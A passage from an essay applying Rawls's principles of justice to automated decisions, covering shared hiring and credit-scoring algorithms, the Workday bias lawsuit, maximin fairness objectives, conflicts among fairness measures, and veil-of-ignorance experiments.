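This advantage comes too late if nobody outside the agency can see the rule until a case reaches court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Carney thinks that later reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors, but that the workings of a new automated scheme would still be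 secret. An Australian could therefore get a false debt cancelled while the same program kept sending letters to others.

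## Algorithms in credit and hiring

Ana can apply to another employer or bank, whereas Australians who dealt with Centrelink had no other benefits agency to turn to. It is therefore harder to argue that private scoring systems belong to the basic structure than that the state's do, even apart from the dispute over whether corporations can belong to it. Much depends on whether other employers and banks would assess Ana independently or repeat the first assessment.

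### How shared software removes the exit

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model on the same data, they wrongly reject the same people, so 30 percent of qualified applicants are rejected by all ten, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

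The table shows what happens if only some of the ten share a model and the others decide separately.

| Employers sharing one model | Separate judgments of each applicant | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 in a million |
| 5 | 6 | 729 in a million |
| 8 | 3 | 2.7 in 100 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 30 in 100 |

When half the employers share a hiring model, nearly every applicant can still be hired somewhere. Most of the harm comes when the last few independent employers adopt it too.

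In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary hiring method wrongs nobody when only one employer uses it. By an arbitrary method they mean one that serves the employer's own aims badly, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. A rejected applicant could complain only if the employer owed it to her to pursue his own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why he would. (Racist hiring does wrong her, whether or not it is efficient.) But when a whole sector uses the same bad method, she loses access to an important part of life. A loss that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary method cannot provide. Even an accurate method may not justify it, since its only merit is that it helps the employers.

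This resembles Rawls's argument about background justice, because each decision is acceptable on its own and the problem is their combined effect. It is also hard to say who should act, since no single employer can restore the applicant's options.

Breaking up a dominant software company might not restore applicants' chances either, because rival companies often train their models on the same data. Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random among models that perform equally well. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If ten employers each toss a coin to decide which model to use, the chance that all ten miss him is 1 in 1,024, and the employers lose nothing. But this works only if the good models reject different people.

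### Measurements of shared errors

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, it trained software on how at least 50 current employees played the games, and the software then recommended for or against applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

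Pymetrics's software advised against every application from 10 percent of the people who applied to four positions and 4 percent of those who applied to ten. It advised against 41.8 percent of applications on average. If its decisions had been independent at that rate, those figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. They were higher partly because pymetrics let applicants play its games only once every 330 days and reused the results, so a poor result could affect someone's applications for most of a year.

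Bommasani and colleagues also obtained the results that 939 applicants would have received from 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, though passing meant only that a recruiter might look at the application. Someone applying to a plausible range of positions would still have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

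Bommasani and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common in that experiment as chance would predict. Possible differences between the two applicant pools weaken the contrast with pymetrics as evidence against shared software. The economists had made their invented applicants about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same people, while the pymetrics applicants may have differed a lot in ability. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they could not tell how many of the 4 percent deserved better.

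Some employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read résumés. Models from different companies vary less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models matched each other's wrong answers more often.

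Kim and colleagues then used real résumés to simulate 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. Even when each firm picked its language model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 percent would have got none. The simulation probably overstates the problem, because all 20 firms used the same job description and some of the résumés may have suited it badly.

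Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined why models agree on which applicants to reject. They gave ten openly available models pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models chose the rival more often than not. The share of applicants excluded was 5.6 percent before the final stage of training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3 percent afterwards. Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which is in one sense an improvement in the models' judgments. But the models also became less favorable to older applicants, and after the final stage they excluded 20.1 percent of those aged 45 or more, compared with 14.5 percent of those aged 35 or less.

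The models were fairly small and the people were invented, so the percentages are weak evidence about any actual employer. But they suggest a limit to Creel and Hellman's remedy of choosing among models at random. It helps Juan, whom some good model would accept, but not an applicant whom every good model ranks low. If the models agree because she lacks skills, she may have a complaint about her schooling, but if they agree because of her age, her complaint is discrimination, and choosing at random between biased models does not address it.

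### Feedback in credit scoring

A lender's decision changes the data that later lenders see. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls by more if she defaults, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. One example, based on American credit scores, adds 75 points for repayment and subtracts 150 for default. If *p* is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the score by an average of 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds.

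Ana's bank puts her chance of repaying at 86 percent and lends only to people at 90 percent or above. At that repayment rate, a loan would have raised her credit score by 43.5 points on average, a gain she misses because the bank refuses her. A customer at 91 percent gets the loan and gains about 55 points on average. The bank applied the same rule to two people with similar chances of repaying, but the next lender will probably see a clear difference between them.

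Liu and colleagues showed that a rule requiring banks to approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group can reduce the group's average credit score. This can happen because a loan to someone with a 60 percent chance of repaying lowers that person's score by 15 points on average.

The model covers only one step and leaves out the price of the loan. A five-year loan of $10,000 costs $193 a month at 6 percent interest and $254 at 18 percent. A borrower the bank considers risky has to pay $61 more a month, so the price itself raises the risk of default, as Pasquale observed.

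*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) describes how a mainstream bank's overestimate of a minority group's credit risk can persist. If the bank refuses to lend to the group's members, it never sees the repayments that would correct its estimate, and a subprime lender lends to them at higher rates instead. A limited subsidy could end this by covering enough of the bank's possible losses for it to start lending and learn the true risk.

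A bad credit record can also affect employment. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) studied a Swedish change in how long missed payments stayed on credit reports. For people on the margins of the credit and labor markets, one more year with a bad record reduced employment by about 3 percentage points. Ana could lose a job as well as a car because of the payment she missed when her benefit stopped.

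### Disparate impact and Mobley v. Workday

American law forbids employers to reject people because of their race. It also forbids disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice excludes one group disproportionately and the employer can't show a business need for it. Regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which they may investigate if one group's pass rate is less than 80 percent of another's. If 60 percent of white applicants pass a test and 45 percent of Black applicants do, the ratio is 75 percent, which is below the threshold.

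Taken together, the pymetrics models passed this test easily. They recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The law applies to particular jobs, so they argue that auditors should test particular jobs too.

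Federal enforcement has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact liability low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and the order did not repeal that law. Protection in lending is less secure. It comes mainly from a regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that protection. In June 2026 Bommasani and colleagues still thought it unclear how the order would affect employment discrimination policy.

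Some states and cities have instead added restrictions. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues note that employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors merge data from several employers, which could hide results like those at pymetrics.

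With less federal enforcement, private lawsuits matter more. The most important is against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports his claim that the algorithm kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

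Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up the age collective and reject the wider classes the plaintiffs want. According to Mills, the hearing on the age collective is on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

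Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's defense against the plaintiffs. The company says it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. In 2023 the European Union's highest court rejected a similar defense from a German credit agency, which had said that lenders made the decisions.

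Workday's argument matters for justice as well as for court procedure. If its customers configure the features so differently that an applicant ranked low by one employer does well with the next, their decisions are more like those of thousands of separate judges than the application of one rule. But if the same people rank near the bottom wherever employers turn the features on, there is a common practice to assess, whoever makes the final decision. Finding out which is the case requires following the same applicants from one employer to another, as Bommasani and colleagues did, rather than counting customers.

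### Whether competition and anti-discrimination law are enough

The market may not correct bad software, despite a common argument that it will. According to that argument, if most employers overlook good people, a rival can profit by hiring them cheaply. This requires the rival to gain by judging independently, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it may not. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a shared ranking that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters.

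For example, three applicants might be worth 100, 20 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters rank them correctly 70 percent of the time and otherwise put the best one last. The software makes that mistake 15 percent of the time. If both firms use recruiters, each hires someone worth 55.5 on average. If only one firm switches to the software, its average rises to 63.75 and its rival's drops to 51.75. The rival then does slightly better by switching too, which leaves both firms with an average of 52.5, lower than when both used recruiters.

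Both firms are now worse off than when they started, because they both overlook the best applicant whenever the software errs, whereas two sets of recruiters seldom make the same mistake at once. Neither firm can gain by returning to its recruiters while the other keeps the software, so competition keeps both using it. This does not happen with every shared tool. If the software erred only 5 percent of the time, each firm would get 57.5. Kleinberg and Raghavan count only what employers gain, so their result gives employers a reason to worry but doesn't show how applicants fare.

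Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reach a more favorable conclusion by looking at applicants. If there are 500 jobs for 1,000 people, 500 people will go without one however firms rank them. With a shared score, anyone who gets one offer gets offers everywhere and can take the job she likes best, so those hired are happier on average. But a mistakenly low score can also shut a strong applicant out of every firm, and a weaker one is hired instead. This is less likely when many firms judge separately, because each applicant needs only one firm to see her merit, and nearly all of the best 500 find work. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

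These results show that shared software need not put more people out of work, but not whether a Rawlsian should accept it. If a shared score overrates one of two equally able people and underrates the other, their prospects differ for as long as the score lasts, contrary to fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle, however, does not clearly favor separate judgments. In Peng and Garg's model, the least able applicants have almost no chance of being hired when many firms judge separately, but some chance when a shared score overrates them.

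The assumption of a fixed number of places also suits hiring better than credit. A warehouse that turns Ana down will hire someone else, but a bank that refuses her does not have to lend the money to anyone. Competition between lenders has a further weakness, because a lender can discover overlooked borrowers only by risking a loan to them, and it may reasonably fear that other banks refused them for good reasons.

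Anti-discrimination law catches only some unfair exclusion, even when agencies enforce it fully. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring model that rejects everyone who went to Williams College because its training data happened to include a few bad employees from there. If every employer used it, those graduates might never get an interview, yet American discrimination law does not protect people on the basis of their college. The law also examines employers one at a time, so each could meet the four-fifths rule even if all of them rejected the same people.

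### When a private score works like a general rule

A private score works much like a law when three conditions hold. First, people need what the score controls access to, such as work or credit. Second, nearly every provider within their reach uses the same score or others that err in the same way. Third, a low score is hard to wait out, because it lasts for years or its effects spread to other decisions.

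National market share is a poor guide to how many of a particular worker's potential employers use a hiring tool. A tool used by 40 percent of the country's employers might cover every warehouse and supermarket in Ana's town, while an accountant there can look for work in several cities. The tool would then act as a general rule for Ana but not for the accountant, much as Hodgson's test of controlling influence suggests. It would not need to cover every employer, since having one independent employer in ten still leaves 9 percent of qualified applicants with nothing.

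The pymetrics system probably did not meet these conditions, because most applicants encountered it only once and could try employers that did not use it. Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to tell whether Workday's system meets them. American credit scoring comes closest to meeting them, because lenders use records from the same three national agencies, most negative entries can stay on those records for seven years, and landlords and some employers also check the records.

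Where these conditions hold, Rawls's principles apply to the scoring system and the laws that govern it, not separately to each firm's threshold. Legislators would have to ask how long a missed payment should count, who may see it, and whether people refused by every lender need a public alternative. Ana's bank could keep its 10 percent limit, but a law could remove her missed payment from the record once the agency admitted that it had stopped her benefit by mistake.

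## Turning Rawls's principles into design objectives

A law about credit records would still leave lenders to decide how to build the software that reads them. To make such software just, engineers have to give it a numerical target, and some have looked for one in Rawls. They have mostly borrowed the difference principle and fair equality of opportunity.

### Minimizing the worst group's error

Engineers usually train a model to minimize its average error. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models using records of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. Model P is wrong about 5 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, which makes 45 + 30 = 75 mistakes, or 7.5 percent overall. Model Q is wrong about 12 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B, which makes 108 + 15 = 123 mistakes, or 12.3 percent overall. If the bank chose by average error, it would pick P, even though P is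 wrong about nearly a third of group B.

The Rawlsian version looks at each group separately. Let ℓ be the loss from a prediction, which here is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If group *g* has *n* members, the average loss of model *f* on that group is

*R*(*f*, *g*) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / *n*.

The designer then chooses the model *f* that minimizes

max over all groups *g* of *R*(*f*, *g*).

The largest group error is 30 percent for P and 15 percent for Q, so this rule selects Q. Computer scientists call the rule minimax because it minimizes the largest loss. It is equivalent to maximin if a smaller loss counts as a larger benefit. Under Q, the bank makes 63 more mistakes about group A to make 15 fewer about group B.

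Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proposed an early version, the "Rawls classifier", in *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*. It also separates people by their true outcome, so members of group B who would repay a loan count separately from those who would default. They objected to rules that require equal error rates because such rules can make even the worst-off group worse off. The table adds two more models to show how the rules differ.

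| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | Lowest average |
| Q | 12% | 15% | 12.3% | Lowest error in the worst group |
| E | 20% | 20% | 20% | Equal error rates |
| F | 8% | 20% | 9.2% | Lowest average with no group above 20% |

Both groups would do better under Q than under E, yet only E has equal error rates. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. The difference principle avoids it by allowing inequalities that benefit the worst off.

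Equality and maximin can lead to the same allocation when a designer can move benefits freely between groups. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, under a condition on the data, the maximin rule for a scarce resource gives every group the same rate of correct awards. If one group had a higher rate, the designer could shift some of its share to the worst-served group and raise the lowest rate.

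Before accepting 63 extra mistakes in group A, the bank should also ask why P does so badly in group B. The bank may have too few records of that group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates the weight a planner gives to a group's errors from the amount of data about that group. More records of group B might reduce the errors there without anyone deciding that those errors matter more than group A's.

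### Individuals, groups and comparable losses

The group version of the rule is only partly Rawlsian. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that it applies maximin between groups but averages within them, as a utilitarian would. Fifteen mistakes in group B count the same whether they fall on its richest members or its poorest. He prefers to minimize the loss of the worst-off individual, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also treats maximin as a form of individual fairness. But the individual version needs losses that come in degrees, and it can't choose between P and Q because each model is completely wrong about somebody.

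Rigobon also offers a compromise between the average and the worst case:

*L* = (1/λ) × ln(average of exp(λℓ)).

When λ is close to zero, *L* is close to the average loss, and as λ grows it approaches the largest individual loss. Suppose one model gives each of ten people a loss of 2, while another gives nine people a loss of 1 and the tenth a loss of 5. The first model scores 2 at every λ. The second scores 1.48 at λ = 0.1, which is better, and 2.85 at λ = 1, which is worse. Rigobon interprets λ as the designer's aversion to risk. At any finite λ, a large enough gain for the many can still outweigh a loss to the worst-off person, which the difference principle does not allow.

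More recent work questions whether losses are comparable across groups in the first place, since some groups are harder to predict than others. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives. Let *R*₀ be a group's loss under a crude baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and *R*\* its loss under the best model for that group alone. A model with loss *R* then has a relative improvement of

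(*R*₀ − *R*) / (*R*₀ − *R*\*),

and the designer maximizes the lowest value across the groups.

For example, the baseline might have error rates of 20 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, while the best achievable rates are 5 and 28 percent. A model with rates of 19 and 28 percent has the lowest worst-group error, but it achieves only a fifteenth of the possible improvement for A. A model with rates of 6 and 29 percent achieves fourteen-fifteenths of the possible improvement for A and half for B, so Han and colleagues' rule selects it.

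The relative improvement rule was also tested on income data from North Dakota, where age helps to predict income far more for non-white workers than for white workers. Another common method, which minimizes the largest gap between a group's loss and its best achievable loss, gave white workers worse predictions than the baseline did. The relative improvement rule gave each group 57 percent of its possible gain.

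This seems a sensible way for groups to share one model, but it is not the difference principle, because a group that starts badly and has little to gain gets no priority. Han and colleagues derive their rule from bargaining theory, in which each side's fallback position affects what it gets. Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to remove such advantages. He also thought a real economy was unlikely to produce cases in which the worst off gain almost nothing while others lose a huge amount, and he dismissed them as abstract possibilities. Such cases are more plausible in machine learning, where one group's outcomes may be hard to predict whatever the designer does.

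### What error rates leave out

Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods, whereas these methods mostly compare how often software is wrong about people. An error can help someone as well as harm them. For example, Ana's neighbor gets a car if the bank wrongly predicts that he will repay his loan, but Ana doesn't get one if the bank wrongly predicts that she will default.

For this reason, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, object to equal accuracy as a standard. They propose maximizing the average benefit to the worst-off group while keeping total error below a limit. They tried this on crime data from American neighborhoods and compared it with a method that evened out over- and underprediction between groups. That method succeeded in evening out the errors but left the disadvantaged group with a much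 lower average benefit. Heidari and colleagues made up the formulas for benefit, so the experiment shows only that the two aims can diverge.

A correct prediction can also leave someone badly off. A model that never made a mistake would pass every test of error rates, even if the bank used it to refuse everyone on a low income. The people whom software predicts least accurately are not necessarily poor, either. Consultants with high but irregular earnings may be harder to score than salaried clerks, so a program that minimized error for the group it predicted worst might help the consultants most.

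Rigobon acknowledges that his method assumes basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity are already in place. This is a large assumption, because Rawls ranked both above the difference principle.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It*, treat maximin as a general pattern and the difference principle as one application of it under particular conditions. A designer who minimizes error for the group with the highest error is using maximin without those conditions. Maximizing the minimum within each system also may not maximize it across society.

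### Fair opportunity as a formula

Heidari and colleagues also apply to software a definition of fair equality of opportunity that economists had worked out. It divides the influences on a person's outcome into circumstances, *c*, such as class or race, and effort, *e*. Effort here means everything for which society may hold people accountable, and it includes talent. Let *F*(*u* | *c*, *e*) be the share of people with circumstances *c* and effort *e* whose outcome is no better than *u*. The definition requires that

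*F*(*u* | *c*, *e*) = *F*(*u* | *c*′, *e*)

for every outcome *u*, every level of effort *e*, and any two sets of circumstances *c* and *c*′. If 70 percent of applicants from rich families with a certain level of effort get an interview, then 70 percent of applicants from poor families with the same level must get one too. People who make more effort may still do better.

Someone has to decide what counts as effort, and different definitions lead to different measures of fairness. If everyone counts as equally deserving, the formula requires equal rates of favorable decisions across groups, a standard known as statistical parity. If effort means the outcome the software tries to predict, such as whether a borrower repays, the formula requires equal rates of false positives and equal rates of false negatives across groups, which computer scientists call equality of odds.

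The second option holds borrowers fully accountable for whether they repay. Heidari and colleagues warn that such outcomes may reflect past injustice. The benefits agency caused Ana's missed payment, but the formula would count it as a lack of effort.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) raises a more basic objection. It summarizes Rawls's principle as "equally talented babies should have equal life prospects", so the principle concerns people's chances to develop their abilities from childhood. When software ranks adults for a job, it is too late to give them those chances.

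They borrow an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In a warrior society, any child may compete to become a warrior, but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win. A test of strength there could be perfectly accurate. If strength counts as effort, the society satisfies the formula, because equally strong candidates have equal chances.

College admissions tests raise the same problem, as Arif Khan and colleagues note. Suppose two equally able students would both score 1,200, but expensive preparation raises one student's score to 1,280. A program that treats the score as a measure of talent will meet the formula by treating the other student the same as everyone else who scored 1,200, including people who are less able but better prepared.

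Heidari and colleagues describe an alternative from the economist John Roemer, which compares people with others in the same circumstances. In their example, Alice has 5 years of education and Anna has 3, while Ben has 7 and Bob has 5. The Rawlsian formula gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have the same education. Roemer's method gives Alice the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex.

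This removes an advantage that the men share, but Bob could object that he does worse than Alice with the same education. The method also attributes the whole difference between the two groups to circumstances, which may not be true. And neither approach gives Anna the education she missed.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A designer usually has to choose among these measures because it is rarely possible to satisfy them all. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which deals with software that predicts reoffending. The same arithmetic applies to loans.

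Let *p* be the share of a group who would default, known as the base rate. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the software misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reliable borrowers whom it wrongly flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really would default. In any group,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

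This follows from counting people. The software correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by the share who are reliable borrowers, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Take two groups of 1,000 people each:

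| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People who would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the software flags | 300 | 120 |
| Reliable borrowers it flags | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 300/400 = 75% | 120/160 = 75% |
| FNR | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, but the software wrongly flags borrowers who would repay four times as often in group C. It could reduce C's false positive rate to 5 percent and keep the PPV at 75 percent by flagging only 100 people there, but it would then miss 425 of the 500 defaulters. Trivial cases aside, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

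In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared predictive values, so each could be right about its own figures.

Heidari and colleagues interpret the conflict as a moral disagreement about what people are accountable for. Under equality of odds, people are accountable for what they actually do, while under equal predictive value they are accountable for the risk they pose, much as the law punishes drunk drivers whether or not they crash. At most one of these views usually suits a given context, so Heidari and colleagues see little reason to demand both measures.

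This helps designers choose, but it takes the base rates as given. A Rawlsian would also ask why people in group C default two and a half times as often. If the reason is low wages or high interest rates, institutions can change *p* itself.

### Choosing principles behind a veil

Another way to choose an objective is to ask people who don't know which choice would benefit them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues did this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a small bonus. The other three members were computer programs, though only participants in the fourth study knew this. Some fields had many more trees than others.

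Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could help the people with the worst fields, or it could help those with the best fields, to collect as many trees as possible. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. In the next three, they were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. Odds 2.6 times as high would raise a share of 50 percent to about 72 percent. In the fifth study, the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the verbal descriptions, and the veil had no statistically significant effect.

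Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants new positions and asked them to choose again. They focused on people whose original choice would now cost them money. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off, 66 percent of those who had chosen from behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 percent.

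The results also bear on Arrow and Harsanyi's suspicion that only an extreme dislike of risk leads people to maximin. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. This evidence is weakened because participants explained their choices only after making them, and may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons.

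The studies offered only two principles, and people given more options have chosen differently. In an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students discussed four principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one group chose to maximize the lowest income. Twenty-three chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and seven reached no agreement. Under the students' favorite principle, the bank would choose model F rather than Q.

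Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. In the main version, 29 of 33 groups chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, and none chose pure maximin. When they varied the language models, 14 of 33 groups using Chinese models chose pure maximin, compared with 4 of 33 using American ones. Designers can't settle on a principle by asking simulated citizens, because the answer depends on the model used.

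Experiments with real people can't settle it either. Rawls was asking which principles free and equal citizens have most reason to accept for their whole lives, and a choice in a tree-harvesting game with a bonus of at most £1.50 is a poor substitute for that. But the experiments suggest that people who don't know their position give more weight to the worst off, and that many stand by that choice when it costs them something.

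### From a whole society to one program

Algorithmic fairness researchers have identified three difficulties in applying the original position to a single program. These difficulties concern attitudes to risk, the choice of stakeholders, and the definition of the least advantaged.

Rawls thought maximin suited only those uncertain choices in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face outcomes they could not accept. Choosing a society's principles meets these conditions, but choosing a film does not, since a viewer can switch off a bad one after ten minutes. A program that avoided every risk of disappointment would also never suggest anything unfamiliar. Caution makes more sense in software for sentencing or medical care, where a mistake can ruin someone's life.

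Rawls's veil of ignorance would hide information that designers need. Nobody could choose between two models without knowing their error rates, and the parties in the original position don't know such probabilities. One response is to use the original position only for broad decisions, such as whether the law should let agencies automate benefit decisions. Another is to let the parties know the probabilities but not their own places in society. The second is more useful for comparing models, but it gives up one of Rawls's reasons for maximin, which is that the parties don't know the probabilities.

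It is also unclear who belongs behind the veil. In Rawls's version, the parties choose for everyone in society. Software that predicts reoffending assigns scores only to defendants, but if a judge releases someone dangerous because of a wrong score, the victim may be someone who never appeared in the data. Taxpayers also pay for every needless detention. A bank's data omit people too poor to apply for a loan. Including all these people could change which outcome counts as the worst.

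The third difficulty is that the least advantaged person in a system may be a victim of its errors. Suppose workers pay $300 a year for unemployment insurance, each has a 10 percent chance of losing their job, and the benefit is $6,000. Software wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid claims. A worker whose valid claim it rejects has lost her job and paid $300 for nothing, so she would have been better off without the scheme. If she counts as the least advantaged, maximin implies that the scheme should be abolished.

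That conclusion is absurd, and Rawls avoids it by comparing the expectations of people in different social positions. Before anyone knows whose claim the software will reject, the scheme is worth 0.1 × 0.98 × $6,000 − $300 = $288 a year to an average worker. But if most of the wrongful rejections fall on seasonal workers, an average for all workers would hide this, so the designer still has to decide how finely to divide the positions.

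### Fair predictions and just allocations

The choice between P and Q concerns the quality of predictions, but a bank or agency also needs a rule for acting on them. *From fair predictions to just decisions* calls a prediction fair if its errors do not depend systematically on a person's characteristics, and reserves the word "just" for the rule that uses the prediction. In one example, a university department predicts researchers' future citation records. It could interview the top tenth of applicants for permanent jobs, or offer career support to the bottom tenth of its own staff. Both rules could use the same software, but the first rewards merit and the second responds to need.

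Even perfect predictions would not determine the right rule. Suppose an employment agency has one training place and knows exactly how much it would help three people:

| Jobseeker | Chance of finding work without training | Chance with training |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | 20% | 25% |
| Marc | 50% | 75% |
| Tom | 80% | 85% |

If the agency wants as many people in work as possible, it should choose Marc, whose chance rises most. If it puts the worst off first, it should choose Leila. It could also hold a lottery, which would treat all three equally. Rawls's principles can't be directly used to choose among the three, since he meant the principles for the institutions that determine how many training places exist and how hard it is to live without a job.

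Hertweck and colleagues argue that group fairness measures test whether departures from a just distribution fall more heavily on some groups than on others, not whether a distribution is just. Suppose the law entitles all poor families to a benefit, but software wrongly refuses 10 percent of migrant families and 3 percent of others. A fairness measure can detect that difference. If the law excludes all migrants and the software applies it perfectly, there are no errors to compare.

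Moral questions are hard to keep out of the prediction itself, because someone has to choose what to predict. *From fair predictions to just decisions* says there is little room for moral debate at this stage, because a prediction should simply be as accurate as possible. But an accurate prediction of the wrong thing can be unjust, as it was when hospitals used spending as a measure of need.

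## Whether fair algorithms add up to just institutions

Even if every bank, employer and agency in Ana's town predicted the right thing and then used maximin to decide who gets what, the worst-off people in the town might not end up as well off as these institutions could make them. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that many proposals for Rawlsian software rely on the unstated and mistaken assumption that they would. The difference principle does not aggregate, meaning that following it in each separate decision does not guarantee that the decisions together satisfy it. Strict equality does aggregate, because equal shares add up to equal totals.

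### Two maximin choices and a worse total

Suppose two public programs, X and Y, pay subsidies to two groups of equal size, A and B. The designers of X can pay each member of A 1 and each member of B 5, written (1, 5), or pay everyone 2, written (2, 2). The designers of Y can choose (5, 1) or (2, 2).

| Choice in X | Choice in Y | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
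| (1, 5) | (2, 2) | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | (5, 1) | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 5) | (5, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

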